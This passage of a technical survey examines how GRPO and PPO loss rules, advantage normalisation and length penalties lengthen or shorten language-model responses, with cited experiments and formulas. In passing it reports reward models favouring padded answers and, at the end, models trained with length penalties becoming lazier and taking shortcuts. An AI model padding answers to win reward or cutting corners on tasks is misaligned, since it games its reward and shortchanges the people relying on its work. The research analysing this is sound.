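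Fein and colleagues have the narrower aim of stopping padding alone from changing whether a correct answer beats a wrong one. They find the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates padded from concise correct answers, then remove it. When they used the corrected reward models to pick the best of 64 responses, the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five models. Average accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. This approach needs examples that differ in length but not in quality, which are much easier to make for a mathematics problem than for a request for advice.

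## How the training loss and length penalties change response length

Training can make responses longer even when the reward doesn't depend on length. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the loss needs a rule for combining rollouts of different lengths, and that rule can favour long or short responses. Almost all the evidence comes from mathematics and number puzzles whose answers are checked by a program, not from human preferences.

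### Dividing by response length

The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts for the prompt, $L_i$ is the length of response $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. Apart from the common factor $1/G$, each token carries a weight of $A_i/L_i$:

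| Response | Advantage | Per token at 100 tokens | Per token at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Correct | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this division favours shorter responses when they are correct and longer ones when they are wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning, produced steadily longer responses during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss may have caused some of this growth.

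Dividing by response length can even make a long wrong response more likely. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a wrong answer of 100 tokens, a correct one of 500 and a wrong one of 1,000, and each has its own logit. Their advantages are −1/3, +2/3 and −1/3. Divided by length, these become −0.0033, +0.0013 and −0.0003, with an average of −0.0008. Training a softmax policy raises the probability of answers whose values are above this average, so the long wrong answer becomes more likely. If every token had equal weight, both wrong answers would become less likely.

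This effect depends on a link between length and correctness. If responses of every length are equally likely to be right, the positive and negative advantages at each length cancel on average, even after division by length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts that responses get shorter when accuracy is high and longer when it is low, but notes that positive and negative contributions roughly balance within a GRPO step, which keeps the effect small. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also expects hard training problems to lengthen responses until the model solves most of them. Training on only one kind of response removes the balance. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that GRPO then favours shorter responses if it uses only correct ones and longer responses if it uses only wrong ones.

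Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with their own version, Dr. GRPO, which replaces the response length in the loss with a constant. Responses grew along with the reward in both runs, but only under GRPO did they keep growing after the reward's growth slowed. On the test problems, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was similar. A Llama model with three billion parameters and extra mathematical pretraining showed the same difference in length. However, Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison can't show which of the two changes was responsible.

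Other measurements are mixed. *R²PO* (2026) reports that, in a test on only 100 school mathematics problems, 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers stayed at 212. *NGRPO* (2025) reports that responses became steadily shorter under GRPO, PPO and DAPO.

Length normalisation may do no lasting harm even when it initially points training in the wrong direction. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) tests this on a small artificial task whose gradient can be computed exactly. The length-normalised update at first pointed slightly away from the true gradient, with a cosine of −0.15 (1 would mean the same direction). After 512 rollouts, the average return had fallen by 0.004 with normalisation and risen by 0.021 without it. After 8,192 rollouts, the average return was higher with normalisation (0.971) than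 without it (0.955).

The problem affects some PPO implementations as well as GRPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five of the open-source PPO implementations they examined do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

### Averaging over all tokens

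The algorithm in *DAPO* (2025) averages the loss over all tokens in the group. For two correct responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens, each token has a weight of 1/1,100, so the longer response gets 91% of the total weight.

That looks like a reason for the policy to write more, and it can be one if long responses are right more often than short ones. But the rule itself doesn't prefer the long response. It pushes up the log-probability of each whole response with equal strength, as the policy gradient requires, whereas dividing by length pushes the short one ten times as hard. (DAPO's rule isn't exactly unbiased, because the total number of tokens varies between groups. Dr. GRPO's constant avoids this.)

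Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object that averaging over tokens lets length decide how much correct and wrong responses count. They propose averaging over tokens separately among the correct and the wrong responses, then weighting the two averages by the number of responses in each set. For the group in the earlier example, with correct responses of 500 and 700 tokens and wrong ones of 800 and 2,000, the three rules divide the total weight as follows:

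| Response | Per-response average | Per-token average | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 25% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Correct, 700 tokens | 25% | 17.5% | 29.2% |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | 25% | 20% | 14.3% |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 25% | 50% | 35.7% |
| All wrong responses | 50% | 70% | 50% |

This imbalance is a constant shift in the advantages, so it biases the average update only when the sampler and learner differ. The objection is therefore strongest for training with truncated sampling or stale rollouts.

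Huang and colleagues compared the three rules over 500 training steps on two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt at temperature 1. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics and coding tests at the end of training.

| Model and training set | Per-response | Per-token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
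| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

The balanced rule had the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings, but two of those leads were only 0.3 points, and it had the highest peak accuracy in only two settings. Its clearest advantage was stability. With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy fell by a little over two points from its peak to the end of training under the balanced rule, compared with about five points under per-token averaging.

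Huang and colleagues expect per-token averaging to do better than per-response averaging when lengths vary widely but correct and wrong responses have similar average lengths. They expect the reverse when lengths vary little but wrong responses are much longer than correct ones. The lengths in their runs fit this account, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B closer to the first case and Qwen3-1.7B closer to the second. However, two models are too few to test it properly, and the comparison is about accuracy, so it doesn't show which rule causes padding.

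Not all growth in response length is padding. In a mathematics run in *VL Norm* (2025), another comparison of averaging rules, a seven-billion-parameter model's responses suddenly lengthened at around steps 300 and 400, and its test accuracy jumped at the same points.

### Negative advantages and the end of the response

Standard-deviation normalisation, the other step that Dr. GRPO removes, can lengthen responses too. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied it in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. A response earned a reward of 0.1 for the right answer format and another 0.9 for a correct answer.

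At the start of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never solved a puzzle, so nearly every reward was 0 or 0.1. If half a group earns 0.1 and half earns 0, normalisation increases the advantages 20-fold, from ±0.05 to ±1. A difference in formatting then counts about as much as the difference between solving and failing a puzzle.

Responses lengthened faster and stayed longer with normalisation than without it. To find out why, Park and colleagues normalised the advantages in two further runs, then set the negative ones to zero in one run and the positive ones to zero in the other. Response length followed the original run without normalisation when only positive advantages remained, and the one with normalisation when only negative advantages remained. They conclude that negative advantages alone caused the early growth.

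A proposed explanation for the longer responses is that a negative advantage lowers the probability of every token in a response, including the end-of-sequence token. Once that token is unlikely enough, the model tends to keep writing after it has given its answer. DPO with a small β also lowered this token's probability. Text after a final answer can't have helped the model find it, so this extra length is not a sign of better reasoning.

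Park and colleagues probably didn't divide each response's loss by its length, because they used the default settings of the training library verl for everything they don't list, and Huang and colleagues describe per-token averaging as verl's default. Negative advantages can therefore lengthen responses with or without that division.

Normalisation lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final average accuracy from 85% to 60%. Park and colleagues say it generally hurts performance, but their three-billion-parameter model scored higher with it (86%) than without it (84%). *Part I* (2025), a study of common training tricks, found that removing normalisation makes training more stable when most rewards in a group are nearly the same, and makes little difference when they vary more. This fits the Countdown result, where the trouble began while the rewards were almost identical.

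### Penalising length directly

Developers who want shorter responses can put length into the reward. DAPO's penalty applies only near the maximum length. If $L_{\max}$ is the limit and $B$ is the size of a buffer before it, the penalty is zero up to $L_{\max} - B$ tokens and then

$$\frac{(L_{\max} - B) - L}{B}$$

until it reaches −1 at the limit. With a limit of 20,480 tokens and a buffer of 4,096, a response of 16,384 tokens loses nothing and one of 18,432 loses half a point. The gradual slope means that a response just over the threshold costs only slightly more than one just under it, whereas failing every cut-off response creates a sudden drop. But this penalty won't shorten a response of 10,000 tokens that needed only 2,000.

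A penalty on every token would shorten responses, but *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model may stop before solving the problem to avoid the accumulated penalty, and that no single penalty size suits problems of different lengths. Discounting the reward for each token avoids the incentive to fail quickly, because a wrong answer gets no reward at any length. But it can leave long correct solutions with almost no reward. At a discount of 0.1% per token, a correct answer keeps 37% of its reward after 1,000 tokens and 5% after 3,000.

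Normalisation can also make the strength of a penalty irrelevant. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) considers a group of correct responses with rewards spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ for the longest and 1 for the shortest. The mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest response has an advantage of

$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

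whatever the value of α. Even a tiny penalty can then produce a large push towards brevity. In the experiments, normalisation made response length fall rapidly and accuracy fell with it. Leaving the advantages unnormalised restores the role of α.

### Shortening only correct responses

Only correct answers should earn a reward for being short. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that rewarding short length only in correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter responses than rewarding it in all answers. If wrong answers also earn the reward, a short wrong answer can score about as well as a long correct one, which gives the model conflicting signals.

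Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, apply the length penalty only once the model can answer correctly. They wait because an early penalty may keep the policy from sampling the longer solutions it needs to learn from. Their method, called Short-RL in earlier work, exempts wrong answers and, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), switches the penalty off if accuracy in the batch drops. Shorter rollouts also reduce the compute needed for training. *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, an earlier version of the paper, reports significantly shorter responses in four settings, with the same or better performance.

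A length penalty that applies only to correct answers can still make some of them less likely, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a reward of 1 for correct responses up to the median length of the group's correct ones, 0.5 for longer correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. If all eight rollouts are correct and half are longer than the median, the average reward is 0.75 and the longer ones have an advantage of −0.25. If a share $p$ of the group is correct and half of those responses are longer than the median, the average is $0.75p$, so long correct responses have a negative advantage when $p$ is above two-thirds. Training therefore starts to discourage long correct responses once the model solves the problem often enough.

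This happened to the Metis reasoning specialist. The report attributes its decline to negative advantages on valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens, not to the limit on response length. The proposed remedy is to set any negative advantage of a correct response to zero. Training still makes short correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. The developers introduced this change after the reasoning specialist had finished training and didn't repeat the run, so the effect on that model is unknown.

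### What shorter reasoning loses

Large reductions in length don't always reduce average accuracy. The method in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) made reasoning 47.3% shorter and raised accuracy by 1.48% across five tests in mathematics and science. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) reports cutting output by over 70% while achieving higher accuracy than earlier shortening methods. Its length penalty is simple truncation, and the paper attributes previous losses of accuracy to poor optimisation rather than to the simplicity of the penalty.

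It is unclear how much of such a reduction comes from the length reward. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that many of these methods train with a shorter maximum length than the original model used, which may shorten responses even without a length reward. A fair test would compare training with and without the length reward under the same limit.

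Averages can also hide losses on hard problems. If a test is 90% easy problems, a model that gains two points on those and loses ten on the hard ones still improves by 0.8 points overall. Extra tokens seem most likely to help on hard problems, for example by letting the model notice a mistake and try again. *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) warns that length penalties can limit this kind of revision. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* says that shortening responses too fast harms exploration and accuracy, and that training on problems that are too easy makes reasoning collapse quickly.

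Shorter reasoning may more faithfully report what influenced the answer. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a LessWrong post, describes training Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics with a length penalty, then giving them multiple-choice questions that contained a hint. The more the penalty had shortened their reasoning on mathematics, the more faithful their reasoning was on these questions, even compared with the original models' responses of the same length. The trained models were also more likely to admit using the hint when asked afterwards. The post doesn't explain the improvement, and reports that the models also became more likely to be lazy and take shortcuts.
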